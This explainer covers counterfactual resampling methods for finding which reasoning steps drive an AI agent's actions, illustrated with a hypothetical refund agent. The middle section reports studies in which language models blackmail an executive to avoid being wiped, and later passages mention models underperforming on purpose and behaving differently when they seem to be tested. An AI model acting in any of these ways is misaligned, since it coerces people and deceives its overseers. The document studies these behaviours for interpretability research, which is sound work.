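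The method for turning random numbers into words also matters. One common method lays the words out along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a stretch equal to its probability, and picks the word whose stretch contains the random number. A small change in probability early in the line shifts every later boundary, so the same number can land on a different word. Mahale simulated two word distributions that could have agreed 82% of the time. With this method, they agreed 63% of the time for a vocabulary of 32 words, but only 0.4% of the time for a vocabulary of 100,000. The exact figures depend on how he generated the distributions, and he did not test a real model.

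### A decisive step that scores exactly zero

An inert step always scores exactly zero on Mahale's chain under common random numbers. It would be natural to conclude that a step with a score of exactly zero is inert, but this is false. On about one run in ten, the recorded random draw makes the tool call reverse the retrieval. Reusing that draw means that *b* is always 1 − *a*, and the outcome becomes:

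y = 0.5 × a + 0.5 × (1 − a) = 0.5

Changing the retrieval now makes no difference, because its effect through the tool call cancels its direct effect. If the investigator holds the tool call at its recorded value, the retrieval has a direct effect of 0.25 in one direction or the other. The score with fresh randomness is also zero on these runs, because the recorded outcome of 0.5 equals the average. More rollouts would not help. Mahale checked 20,000 runs and found the reversal in 9.7% of them.

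The cancellation is exact only if the two paths have equal weight, and Mahale found no exact zeros at the other weights tried. But paths with nearly equal weights still nearly cancel, so a step can score close to zero even when its direct effect is much larger. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, for example, the retrieval would score only 0.05 on the reversed runs, although its direct effect is 0.225.

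In this chain, comparing rollouts with and without the retrieval avoids the problem, because the tool call only occasionally reverses the effect and the average stays large. The comparison fails if the two paths regularly have opposite effects. Mahale gives the example of a retrieval that supports an approval but also causes a later check to raise a flag. Sentence 3 could work like this if the thought of an exemption made the agent more willing to pay and also prompted it to look up the policy, which contains no exemption. The investigator could test this by holding the later look-up fixed while changing sentence 3.

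She should then report the direct and indirect effects separately, rather than the share of the total effect that passed through later steps, because Mahale shows that this share can exceed one. In his example, a direct effect of −0.10 and an indirect effect of 0.40 give a total of 0.30, so the share is 4/3. He had planned to rank steps by this share before he noticed the problem.

### Regeneration with the original random draws

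Common random numbers do not solve preemption. In the refund example, let *u* and *v* be the random numbers between 0 and 1 that the model drew in the original run. If sentence 3 lacks the exemption idea, the idea returns later when *u* is below 0.95. The agent then issues the refund if *v* is below a threshold, which is 0.95 when the trace contains the idea and 0.10 when it does not.

The recorded run ended in a refund, so *v* was below 0.95. The value of *u* made no difference because sentence 3 had already stated the idea. The investigator replaces sentence 3 and replays the run with the same *u* and *v*. If *u* is below 0.95, the idea returns and the agent issues the refund again. The effect is then exactly zero, and every repeat of the replay gives the same result.

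Removing sentence 3 prevents the refund only if *u* is at least 0.95 and *v* is at least 0.10. Among runs that ended in a refund, the probability of this is:

0.05 × (0.95 − 0.10) / 0.95 ≈ 0.045

Averaged over all runs, including those without a refund, the effect is 0.0425, the same as with fresh randomness. Sharing the random draws changes only how the effect is distributed across runs, so that most now give exactly zero and a few give a complete reversal. Results from real traces would be less clear-cut, since different replacements for sentence 3 could change the chance that the idea returns.

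The exact zero correctly answers the but-for test. If the investigator also keeps the idea out of the later steps, as in the recorded run, removing sentence 3 would have prevented about 89% of the recorded refunds. She should not hold every later step fixed, because sentence 7 would then still lead to the refund. The text she holds fixed may also be text the model would rarely have written.

### What would have happened in a model that samples

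The replay with *u* and *v* assumes there is a definite answer to how this run would have gone without sentence 3. Researchers disagree about whether that assumption makes sense for a model that picks its words at random.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) define the counterfactual as the text that the same sampling noise produces after a change. Both papers separate this noise from the model's probabilities. For each possible next token, the sampler adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of the token's probability, then picks the token with the highest total. This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, and once the noise is known, the whole text follows from it.

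The Gumbel method tends to stay close to the original text. The model will choose the same token as in the original run unless some other token has become relatively more likely. Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve and let the model continue. The new story matched the original through the next sentence and the start of the one after when they reused the original noise, but for only a few words when they used new noise.

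Chatzi and colleagues store what they need to recreate the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues can also start from a finished text without saved noise, by sampling noise values that would have produced it. This gives them a range of possible counterfactuals rather than one.

Beckers (2025) argues in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* that none of this is necessary. On his account, the recorded run shows what the model did with the recorded text, not what it would have done with a different text. To find out what might have happened after a different prompt, one runs the model again. The same reasoning seems to apply to a trace cut at sentence 3, because every later word depends on the changed text. On that reasoning, the refund had a 90.75% chance of happening anyway, and there is no further fact about what would have happened in this particular run.

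Beckers's main objection to the Gumbel method is that other samplers would reproduce the same probabilities but give different counterfactuals. He describes two models that behave identically, yet one gives a counterfactual outcome a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the choice of sampler matters, but defend theirs by citing its stability and precedent in research on human choice. Beckers replies that one can impose stability without the Gumbel method, and that favoring outcomes close to the original is unhelpful when the aim is to find changes that would have made a difference.

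This objection is strong when an investigator has only the text and has to assume a sampler. It is weaker if the agent used Gumbel noise and someone stored it, because the replay then follows the mechanism that produced the run. The dispute hardly matters for average effects, because Surio and colleagues prove that sharing the noise leaves the average unchanged if the tools are deterministic and no draw is used twice within a run. Both sides would also give sentence 3 a low score, either as a small change in probability or as an exact zero on most runs.

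Even someone who accepts the Gumbel account may not want to apply it to individual tokens, because the same token can mean different things in different contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene, the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the noise from the first scene makes option 2 more likely in the second, although the agent's first choice was the cautious one. The paper proposes grouping actions by meaning and drawing the inference over those groups. In the refund trace, noise that favoured "yes" when the agent asked whether the customer was exempt could favour "yes" again when it asks whether the policy forbids the refund.

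An agent's surroundings add randomness that nobody recorded. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, studied an agent that configures a mobile network. They reused the agent's stored noise and used a simulator to infer the network's noise. Their average error in predicting the network's throughput under a different request was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the real system. This is encouraging, but a mobile network is probably easier to simulate well than a disappointed customer.

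### Choosing the next check

The table starts with the checks that use rollouts the investigator already has.

| Reading of the near-zero score | Check | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Too few rollouts | See whether the confidence interval includes an effect large enough to matter | Draw more rollouts |
| No alternative at that point | Count how often the redrawn step differs from the original | Collect the rare replacements that differ, or test an earlier step |
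| The idea regenerates | Search the rollouts for later statements of the idea | Keep the idea out of the whole trace and measure again |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel | Hold the relevant later steps fixed and change the step again | Report the direct and indirect effects separately |
| The step is inert | Confirm that the effect stays near zero after all the checks above | Look for the cause in other steps or combinations of steps |

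## Removing an idea from the whole trace

If the exemption idea keeps returning after the investigator replaces sentence 3, she has to keep it out of every later sentence too and measure the refund rate again. Macar and colleagues developed a method for this and used it on their blackmail traces. The method produces two numbers for each sentence. Resilience is the number of rounds of resampling needed before the idea stays out of the trace. Counterfactual++ importance is how much the outcome changes when the idea appears nowhere in the rest of the trace.

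### Counting the rounds an idea survives

The investigator cuts the trace just before the target sentence and lets the model write a new continuation, as in single-step resampling. She then uses an embedding model to find the sentence most similar to the target anywhere in the new continuation. If the similarity is above a threshold, she treats the idea as having returned, counts one round, and resamples from just before the matching sentence. She stops when no new sentence is above the threshold or when she reaches a maximum number of rounds.

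Suppose she removes sentence 3 and the agent writes in sentence 6 that regular customers sometimes get exceptions. She cuts there, and in sentence 9 the agent mentions a loyalty exemption again. She cuts again, and the agent finishes without mentioning it, so the idea has a resilience of 2.

If an idea has the same chance *r* of returning in every round, it survives *r*/(1 − *r*) rounds on average, or 19 rounds when *r* is 95%. In practice the chance probably falls with each round, because each cut leaves less of the trace in which the idea could return. For the same reason, an idea near the start of a trace will tend to score higher than one near the end.

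Every round compares the new text with the original sentence, which is sensible because small differences can add up. *Global CoT Analysis*, which groups similar sentences across hundreds of traces, at first merged any two that were close enough. This produced chains in which each sentence resembled the next but the first had little in common with the last.

The printed algorithm cuts the trace at the sentence that most closely matches the idea, which may not be the earliest match. If the idea returns loosely worded in sentence 5 and almost word for word in sentence 8, the algorithm cuts before sentence 8 and leaves sentence 5 in place. Later rounds check only new sentences, so the procedure can stop while the idea is still in the trace. Cutting at the earliest sentence above the threshold would fix this.

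### The formula for counterfactual++ importance

The second number compares two distributions of outcomes:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

Sᵢ is the target sentence, and Tⱼ is the sentence at position *j* in a rollout that starts without it. The sign ≉ means their similarity is below the threshold. A is the outcome with the target in place, A′ is the outcome without it, and D is the KL divergence.

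The single-step score has the same form but requires only Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ, so it still counts rollouts in which the idea returns later. Excluding those rollouts raises the divergence in the refund example from 0.015 to 2.38 nats.

### What drove the blackmail

In the blackmail scenario, which comes from earlier research at Anthropic, an email assistant finds out that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. Johnson is due to wipe the assistant about seven minutes after its session starts, and the emails show that exposing the affair would destroy his marriage.

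Macar and colleagues ran this scenario on Qwen-32B, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1-0528, with 20 blackmail traces per model and 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the wipe to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

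Self-preservation sentences survived only about one to four rounds, fewer than any other category in all four models. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose the affair, scored higher, although they had not stood out in the single-step scores. In a later presentation, the researchers reported that sentences identifying leverage also had higher resilience and importance. They think the decision to blackmail came from noticing the leverage and forming a plan, and that the self-preservation sentences were mostly rationalizations.

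The labelling rules make the low score for self-preservation more convincing. GPT-4.1-mini had to label plans that emphasized survival as self-preservation, which should have raised that category's score if plans matter.

With only two outcomes, a divergence of 0.003 would mean that the blackmail rate shifted by less than two percentage points from 95%, or by about four from 50%. These divergences are surprisingly small, since sampling noise alone would give about 0.01 between two sets of 100 rollouts. Either the researchers pooled rollouts before comparing them, or nearly all the rollouts ended the same way. If nearly all ended in blackmail with or without self-preservation, something else in the trace or the prompt may have been enough to produce it, which would also explain why removing self-preservation changed so little.

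The higher score for plans has a different weakness. A model that is going to send a blackmail email will usually write down the plan, so rollouts without the plan are mostly ones in which the model decided against blackmail, for whatever reason. The refund trace would have the same problem if the investigator tested sentence 7, "the refund can go ahead". Very few rollouts without this idea will end in a refund, so sentence 7 would score highly even if it only recorded a decision the agent had already made.

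Macar and colleagues say their null result on self-preservation is not definitive, because their method looks only at text. They still find it suggestive, because a model reasoning about a complicated situation often has to write down its goals to work with them. They also warn that their experiments cover only a few specific prompts. The threat of the wipe stays in the prompt throughout, so a model could respond to it without writing about its survival.

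Some related evidence comes from a different scenario, in which models underperformed on mathematics problems. In a comment on *Why Did My Model Do That?*, one of its authors says that experiments on DeepSeek R1 counted against a self-preservation motive and that the main results replicated on OpenAI's o3. The author is less confident about o3 because its full reasoning was not available.

### Filtering out the idea and blocking it

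The investigator can measure what happens without the exemption idea by filtering, which means drawing ordinary rollouts and keeping only those in which the idea never returns, or by blocking, which means intervening whenever the idea is about to return. The two methods can give quite different results.

Suppose that after she removes sentence 3, the agent opens the shop's policy page in 10% of rollouts, before the idea can reappear. Reading the page makes the agent less likely to think of an exemption and less likely to issue a refund for any other reason.

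| | Agent opens the policy page | Agent does not open it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rollouts | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that the idea fails to return | 40% | 1 in 90 |
| Refund rate without the idea | 2.5% | 40% |

The idea stays away in 4% of all rollouts with the page open and in 1% with it closed, which together make the 5% used so far. Filtering gives this refund rate:

(0.04 × 0.025 + 0.01 × 0.40) / 0.05 = 0.10

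Blocking keeps the idea out of every rollout, so the two groups keep their original shares:

0.10 × 0.025 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.3625

The refund rate with the idea is 0.95, so the idea's estimated effect is 0.85 by filtering and about 0.59 by blocking. The estimates differ because the agent read the policy page in 80% of the filtered rollouts but in only 10% of all rollouts, so filtering attributes part of the page's effect to the exemption idea.

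Blocking is the right method if she wants to know how much the refund depended on the idea. Keeping the idea out would have prevented about 62% of the recorded refunds, less than the 89% estimated earlier from the filtered rate.

Filtering can also make an effect look too small. If the exemption idea tended to be absent when the agent had found another reason to give a refund, such as a faulty product, the filtered rollouts would contain too many refunds. A similar problem reversed a result in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), which studied how reasoning affects language models' answers under uncertainty. Capable models did worse when researchers assigned them more reasoning, but the effect changed sign when the analysis used the number of steps the models actually wrote. That number depends on the assignment and on other things that may also affect the answer, just as the absence of the exemption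 idea may depend on things that also affect the refund.

### What the algorithm and the formula compute

The resilience algorithm is a form of blocking, because it cuts the trace where the idea returns and makes the model write something else. It keeps the text before the cut, including any visit to the policy page, so a trace isn't excluded just because the idea was hard to remove. But it returns only the number of rounds and does not compute an effect.

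The formula for counterfactual++ importance describes filtering, since it conditions on rollouts in which the idea is absent. Applying it to ordinary rollouts gives a refund rate of 0.10. Macar and colleagues say they used the resilience analysis to identify the rollouts without the idea, but they don't specify how rollouts from different rounds enter the calculation. If they used the final trace from each run of the algorithm, the result could be closer to that of blocking.

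How close it gets depends on the maximum number of rounds. The next table assumes that the idea is equally likely to return in each round and that the investigator drops any trace that still contains it after the last round.

| Maximum rounds | Traces that lose the idea | Refund rate in those traces | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 71% | 0.35 | 0.60 |
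| No maximum | 100% | 0.36 | 0.59 |

The procedure is the same as filtering if the maximum is one round, and with a maximum of ten the investigator would still lose most of the traces in which the agent never opened the policy page.

The same example shows that resilience adds information to the regeneration rate. The idea would survive an average of 1.5 rounds with the page open and 89 with it closed, or about 80 overall. A uniform regeneration rate of 95% would give an average of only 19. The average of 80 describes neither group well, so looking at the whole distribution of scores is better.

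If the investigator has only ordinary rollouts, she can correct the filtered rate by calculating it separately for rollouts with and without the policy page, then weighting the results by 10% and 90%. This again gives 0.3625, but the correction works only if she knows that the page matters and has enough rollouts of each kind. Blocking the idea doesn't require her to know why it is absent from some rollouts.

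Blocking also makes the trace less realistic. With the policy page closed, the agent leaves out the exemption idea in only 1 of 90 rollouts, so the blocked refund rate is based mostly on text the agent would rarely write. Mahale faces the same problem when he changes an earlier action but keeps a later one as recorded. In his main example, the agent would have taken the recorded later action only about 10% of the time after the change. He recommends treating the resulting estimate of the indirect effect as a bound. He also advises against averaging these probabilities, because the average can hide the case that matters. In the refund example, an overall figure of 5% would hide the difference between 40% and 1 in 90.

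### Deciding whether the idea has returned

Both methods depend on recognizing the idea when it returns. Macar and colleagues count a sentence as a return if its similarity to the original is above the median, but the median doesn't mark where the meaning changes. Even if nearly all the replacements in the set are paraphrases, about half of them will count as different.

The algorithm also takes the closest match from the whole continuation, so a false match is more likely in a long continuation. If an unrelated sentence passes the threshold 2% of the time, at least one of 50 will pass about 64% of the time. Each false match raises the resilience score or discards a usable rollout.

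Missed paraphrases are more damaging. Suppose the agent writes "we can make an exception given her history with us" and the sentence falls below the threshold. The investigator then counts the rollout as free of the idea, although the idea led to the refund. Since true absences are rare, even a few misclassified rollouts make up a large share of those she keeps. The effects below are for the policy-page example, with no limit on the rounds of repeated resampling.

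| Returns of the idea that the threshold misses | Effect by filtering | Effect by repeated resampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.18 |

A threshold that misses one in twenty returns of the idea cuts the filtered effect roughly in half. Repeated resampling suffers even more, because each round is another chance to miss a paraphrase. With the policy page closed, about 82% of the traces that seem to have lost the idea would still contain it. The method is therefore most likely to underestimate the effect of ideas that are hard to remove.

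Lowering the threshold would catch more paraphrases but also group ideas that lead to different actions. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting such statements at the start of the model's reasoning moved compliance in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 cases. An embedding model could easily treat the two statements as the same idea, and the average of their effects might be close to zero.

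Sentences that combine several ideas also cause trouble. If sentence 3 also mentions that the customer joined nine years ago, a later remark about her account history may be mistaken for a return of the exemption. *Global CoT Analysis* splits such sentences into smaller pieces and uses a language model to judge borderline matches. Its first version relied on the judge's verdict for each pair and sometimes merged unrelated ideas, so the final version merges groups only when the judge accepts most of the pairs between them.

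An investigator who suspects one idea has an easier task, because she can ask a judge model specifically whether a sentence suggests that loyal customers may be exempt. She should also read the rollouts that the judge classified as free of the idea. At a regeneration rate of 95%, there will be few of them, and the judge's mistakes matter most there.

### Few usable rollouts and a high cost

The exemption idea is absent from only about five of every 100 rollouts without sentence 3. That may be enough to notice a drop from 95% to 10%, but not to tell filtering and blocking apart. On average, the agent opened the policy page in four of those five rollouts and left it closed in one. More than a third of the time, a set of 100 would contain no idea-free rollout with the page closed, so the investigator could not correct for whether the page was opened.

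She would need about 200 rollouts to get about ten usable replacements, the minimum that Bogdan and colleagues recommend for the single-step score. She would need about 2,000 rollouts to get 100 that are free of the idea, or 10,000 if the regeneration rate were 99%. Even with 1,000 rollouts, only about ten would be free of the idea with the page closed, so the standard error of the corrected refund rate would be about 0.14.

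Repeated resampling uses more traces but needs many rounds. In the policy-page example, removing the idea would take about 81 continuations per trace on average, or more than 8,000 for 100 traces. It would take less computation to check each sentence as soon as the agent writes it and redraw only that sentence if it contains the idea. The resilience algorithm instead checks for a match only after the model has finished the continuation.

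Macar and colleagues consider the compute required to be the main limitation of their approach, and think the approach suits offline analysis better than live monitoring. They suggest running fewer rollouts by focusing on selected positions. For the refund, the investigator could use single-step rollouts, which take less compute, to find ideas that often return, then block only those.

Newer work needs a similar amount of computation. *Counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour*, which builds on their paper, drew 93,750 continuations for 250 conversations. This gave 25 for each combination of conversation, cutting point and prompt, too few to detect a difference smaller than 0.3 in a single conversation. The analysis used a statistical model to combine information across cutting points and questions.

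### Instructions and changes to the source

Telling the agent not to consider an exemption would be much easier, but the instruction would itself put the idea into its context. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that receive an answer and then write reasoning to support it. Telling such a model not to reveal the answer can make the answer influence its reasoning more, even when the model avoids copying it. The paper compares this to people trying not to think of a white bear and suggests that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The paper's method instead gives the model an outline to follow, which directs it towards something else. An outline for the refund decision could not point to the policy, because that would change more than the exemption idea.

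The investigator could instead remove whatever prompts the idea. Singh, Kroiz and colleagues took this approach in *Why Did My Model Do That?* with an agent that had to improve a funding email. The agent found a legal review showing that the main client was using the company's product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi K2.5, the model they studied most closely, warned investors in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when they removed the ethical content and to zero when they replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

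For the refund agent, the source might be a line in the customer's record saying she has been with the shop for nine years. Without that line, the agent may never generate the exemption idea, so there is nothing to detect or block. But removing the line might also make the agent less generous for other reasons. Singh and colleagues found changes to the prompt and environment by far their most effective way to test a hypothesis, but they warn that it is hard to know exactly what such a change has altered.

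### Coding models and agents with tools

Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, applied on-policy resampling to models that write code. They had trained these models to use type hints (optional notes about the kind of data a variable holds) more often in contexts that looked like tests. Resampling removed every detectable mention of being tested from the reasoning of their main model, which was based on Nemotron. The difference in type-hint use between test and deployment contexts remained at 7.0% in that model and at 65.3% in a smaller Qwen3.5 model.

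The detector may have missed some mentions, but that can't easily explain the larger gap. More probably, the models had learned to respond directly to the context without needing to mention it in their reasoning. Models trained to show a particular behavior may differ from ordinary models in this way, but the result still supports Macar and colleagues' caution about self-preservation, because the behavior persisted after the words were removed.

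An influence can also be present in the text without any sentence stating it. *Counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour* gave Qwen3.5 estimation questions with a bet attached, so that a high answer would send money to a good cause and a low one to a bad cause, or the reverse. It then cut the reasoning at several points and continued it with the bet removed from the prompt. When the cut came one-fifth of the way through, usually before the model had written an estimate, the continuations still showed 88% of the original bias. The bias seems to have entered through assumptions, such as the size of a crocheted shawl. A search for sentences about the bet would miss those assumptions.

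Tests of tool-using agents have so far mostly changed a single step, as in Shah's replay tool. *CausalFlow* (2026) likewise replaces a step in a failed run and executes the later ones again. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents that a search agent receives at one step, then replays the run from there. Researchers can then attribute any later difference to the missing document, but if nothing changes, the agent may have found the same document in its next search.

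Whole-trace removal should be easier in that setting than in prose, because the investigator can identify a document by its identifier and remove it from every later search. She needs a similarity threshold only if other documents contain the same information. No published study seems to have combined this kind of removal with the resilience procedure, so there is little evidence on how often an agent uses its tools to recover a removed idea.

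Keeping one idea out of a whole run may not reveal its influence if other ideas are enough to produce the action. When Singh and colleagues changed the country in the funding scenario from Myanmar to Sweden, the agent warned investors about as often as before. The change lowered the warning rate only after they had also removed several other reasons to warn investors.

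## Testing steps in combination

An idea can also survive removal because the agent wrote it down twice. Suppose the loyalty exemption appears in sentences 3 and 8, and the investigator keeps it out of every other sentence. The refund rate is 0.10 with neither statement and 0.95 with either one or both. If she deletes only one of them, the other keeps the rate at 0.95, so each sentence scores zero. But if she starts with neither statement and adds one, the rate rises by 0.85.

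### Dividing an effect between two steps

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way of dividing a total among contributors whose effects overlap. Imagine adding the steps to the trace one at a time. Each step contributes whatever the refund rate gains when it joins the steps already there, and its Shapley value is the average of this gain over every possible order:

φᵢ = (1 / n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

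Here *n* is the number of steps under test and the sum runs over all *n*! orders. S is the set of steps that come before step *i* in a given order, and v(S) is the refund rate when only those steps are present.

Sentences 3 and 8 can be added in two orders. Sentence 3 adds 0.85 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.425. Sentence 8 has the same value. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, which here is 0.85, the difference between having both sentences and having neither.

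Suppose the agent needs two different steps. It writes in sentence 3 that loyal customers may be exempt and in sentence 5 that nine years with the shop makes this customer loyal. The refund becomes likely only if both sentences are present.

| | OR: either step is enough | AND: both steps are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refund rate with neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refund rate with only one | 0.95 | 0.10 |
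| Refund rate with both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Effect of removing one when both are present | 0 | 0.85 |
| Effect of adding one when neither is present | 0.85 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.425 | 0.425 |

Removing one step at a time attributes no effect to either step in the OR case. In the AND case, it attributes the whole effect to each step, for a total of 1.70 when there is only 0.85 to explain. The Shapley value avoids both errors but gives the same shares in both columns. An investigator who reports only the shares leaves out the most useful fact, which is whether one step would have been enough, so she should also report the refund rates.

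The OR problem also occurs when several agents work together. In one case in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reference scores for three roles were 3, 11 and 0. Removing one role at a time gave scores of 0, 8 and 0, although no agent had a duplicate.

### Shapley values from an agent's rollouts

Shah tested the AND case on an artificial agent whose run ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. A third step has no effect on the outcome. In his tool, v(S) is the share of runs that end badly when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agent redraws all the others. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps that matter and about 0 for the third. Their sum was 0.909, and the true total was 0.91.

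A total of 0.91 implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redraws it, because 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing one step while the other stays bad prevents the failure 70% of the time, so the two steps' separate effects add up to 1.4. If the agent redraws the other step, keeping the first one bad raises the failure rate only from 0.09 to 0.30, an effect of 0.21. Each step's Shapley value is the average of 0.70 and 0.21, or 0.455.

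Regeneration is a problem here too, because the exemption idea usually returns when the tool holds neither sentence 3 nor sentence 8 fixed. Only 0.0425 is then left to divide between the two sentences, so each gets about 0.02. The investigator still has to keep the idea out of the rest of the trace while measuring each combination.

Each v(S) is also an estimate from random rollouts. *llmSHAP* (2025), which uses Shapley values to score parts of a model's input, finds that storing one result per combination and reusing it saves time and guarantees that the scores obey the Shapley rules. Shah does not reuse results, because every order would then repeat the same random error and the confidence intervals would be far too narrow. With only a few steps, the investigator can reuse results without understating the uncertainty by drawing plenty of rollouts for each combination once, storing the counts,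 and calculating the uncertainty from them.

### Testing a step with its context intact and corrupted

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, make only two comparisons per step. They measure how much the model's confidence in its answer changes when they corrupt the step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the earlier steps corrupted as well:

N = P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)

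F = P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)

True-Thinking Score = (|N| + |F|) / 2

Here *y* is the answer the model gives after the full trace, C is the earlier steps, *s* is the step under test, and a prime marks a corrupted version. N shows whether the step was necessary given everything before it. F shows whether the step can support the answer when the earlier steps no longer do. Corrupting a step means adding or subtracting up to 3 from its numbers, or deleting the step if it has none. The model has to answer immediately after the step.

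The paper now covers models released in 2026. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call steps with scores this low decorative. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps preserved most of its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

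The sufficiency term seems to add information. Zhao and colleagues used the scores to find a direction in a model's internal activations that controls whether it uses a step. Pushing the activations along or against that direction flipped 38.0% of answers in one test and 62.5% in another. When they chose the steps by the necessity term alone, 10.0% and 41.6% of answers flipped.

For the two statements of the exemption, assume that forcing the agent to decide on the spot gives the same refund rates as letting it continue. Sentence 8 has N = 0, because sentence 3 already supports the refund, and F = 0.85, so its True-Thinking Score is 0.425. Its Shapley value is the same because both methods average the same two comparisons. The methods give different results when there are more statements. With five interchangeable statements, each has a Shapley value of 0.17, but the second to fifth each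 have a True-Thinking Score of 0.425.

The scores differ for the first statement, sentence 3. It scores 0.85 in the OR case because nothing before it supports the refund. In the AND case it scores zero because the agent has to decide before it has written sentence 5, so an investigator would wrongly call sentence 3 decorative even though the refund depended on it.

The published method also needs changing for this kind of text. Zhao and colleagues corrupt earlier steps by changing only the numbers, so a sentence about loyal customers would stay unchanged and sentence 8 would score zero on both terms. For commonsense questions, they had GPT-5 write subtly false versions of steps, and the refund trace would need something similar. Keeping the signs of N and F would also be better, because the absolute values give a step against the refund the same credit as a step for it.

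### Pruning a trace to the steps it needs

Another approach is to shorten the trace until every remaining step matters. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first check that the whole trace leads to the correct answer. Then, taking the steps in order, they replace each one with an alternative, have a model write the rest of the trace several times, and score the results with a validation model. They keep a step only if replacing it lowers the average score enough.

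The procedure shortened traces considerably. In one setting, the average MATH-500 trace fell from 50.3 steps to 11.0, while accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.3%. The accuracy gain is hard to interpret because the procedure takes the correct answer as an input.

The procedure tests only the whole trace for sufficiency and tests individual steps only for necessity. Zhao and colleagues criticize this, noting that the earlier steps always stay unchanged. In the OR case, the procedure may drop sentence 3 because the exemption idea returns in the rollouts. As printed, the algorithm tests later steps against the original earlier ones, including those it has already dropped. Sentence 8 therefore looks unnecessary too, and the pruned trace gives no reason for the refund. The paper's text describes the pruning as iterative, which would avoid this problem if each test started from the shortened trace.

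The algorithm requires the new text to differ in meaning from the text it replaces, which would amount to whole-trace removal. The published prompts are much weaker. They instruct the model not to repeat previous steps, and one version includes the removed step and adds that the next step must not match its meaning. Even that version doesn't stop the idea from returning two sentences later.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, by Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, looks for a core reasoning subsequence, which is the shortest selection of steps that is both sufficient and attainable. A selection is sufficient if the model answers correctly at least four times out of five when it sees only those steps and has to answer at once. It is attainable if the model assigns the shortened text a reasonably high probability. Without the attainability condition, a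 bare statement of the answer would count as a core.

Nikankin and colleagues began testing groups of steps partly because changing single steps had rarely affected the answer. They had hoped to sort steps by function, and had tried deleting a step, replacing it with filler, paraphrasing it, and replacing its internal activations with an average from unrelated contexts.

Before searching for a core, the researchers removed any step that stated the answer or was enough to produce it alone. Sentence 7 of the refund trace, "the refund can go ahead", would probably be removed at this stage, so it could no longer obscure the role of sentence 3. Only a third to about 70% of the correct traces still led to the answer afterwards, which makes the remaining sample selective. The researchers then cut each trace to its sufficient prefix, the shortest opening stretch that still gives the right answer.

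A prefix of *p* steps has 2ᵖ subsets, so Nikankin and colleagues delete steps greedily, keeping each deletion only if the remaining steps still meet both conditions. They compared three ways of deciding what to delete first.

| Order of deletion | Size of the core, as a share of the sufficient prefix |
|---|---|
| By each step's influence on later steps, measured inside the model | 18.0–30.8% |
| Random | 21.8–33.4% |
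| By the judgement of another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 31.4–42.5% |

The ranges cover five models and two sets of mathematics problems. The internal measure gave the smallest core in nine of the ten combinations, and random order gave the smallest in the other. Random order also gave a smaller core than the judge model in all ten, which suggests that asking a model to read the trace may be a poor way to find the important steps.

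Greedy deletion stops when removing any remaining step would change the outcome. The remaining steps form the core, which can depend on the order of deletion. In the OR case, the core keeps either sentence 3 or sentence 8, whichever the procedure tries to delete second. The steps in the core are together enough for the outcome, but a step left out may still have played a part.

Of these three methods, only the one by Yu and colleagues could reveal regeneration, because the model writes new reasoning after the change. Someone still has to search that new text for the removed idea. The other two methods make the model answer immediately, so they test only the support in the text already written.

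### Repairing several faults at once

The clearest test of joint removal comes from a simulated payment system. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) studied agents that handle problem payments while messages between the payment processor, the ledger and the bank arrive late, twice or not at all. The agents were deterministic programs rather than language models, so Sharma could repair any message, replay the episode exactly and see how much money the repair saved.

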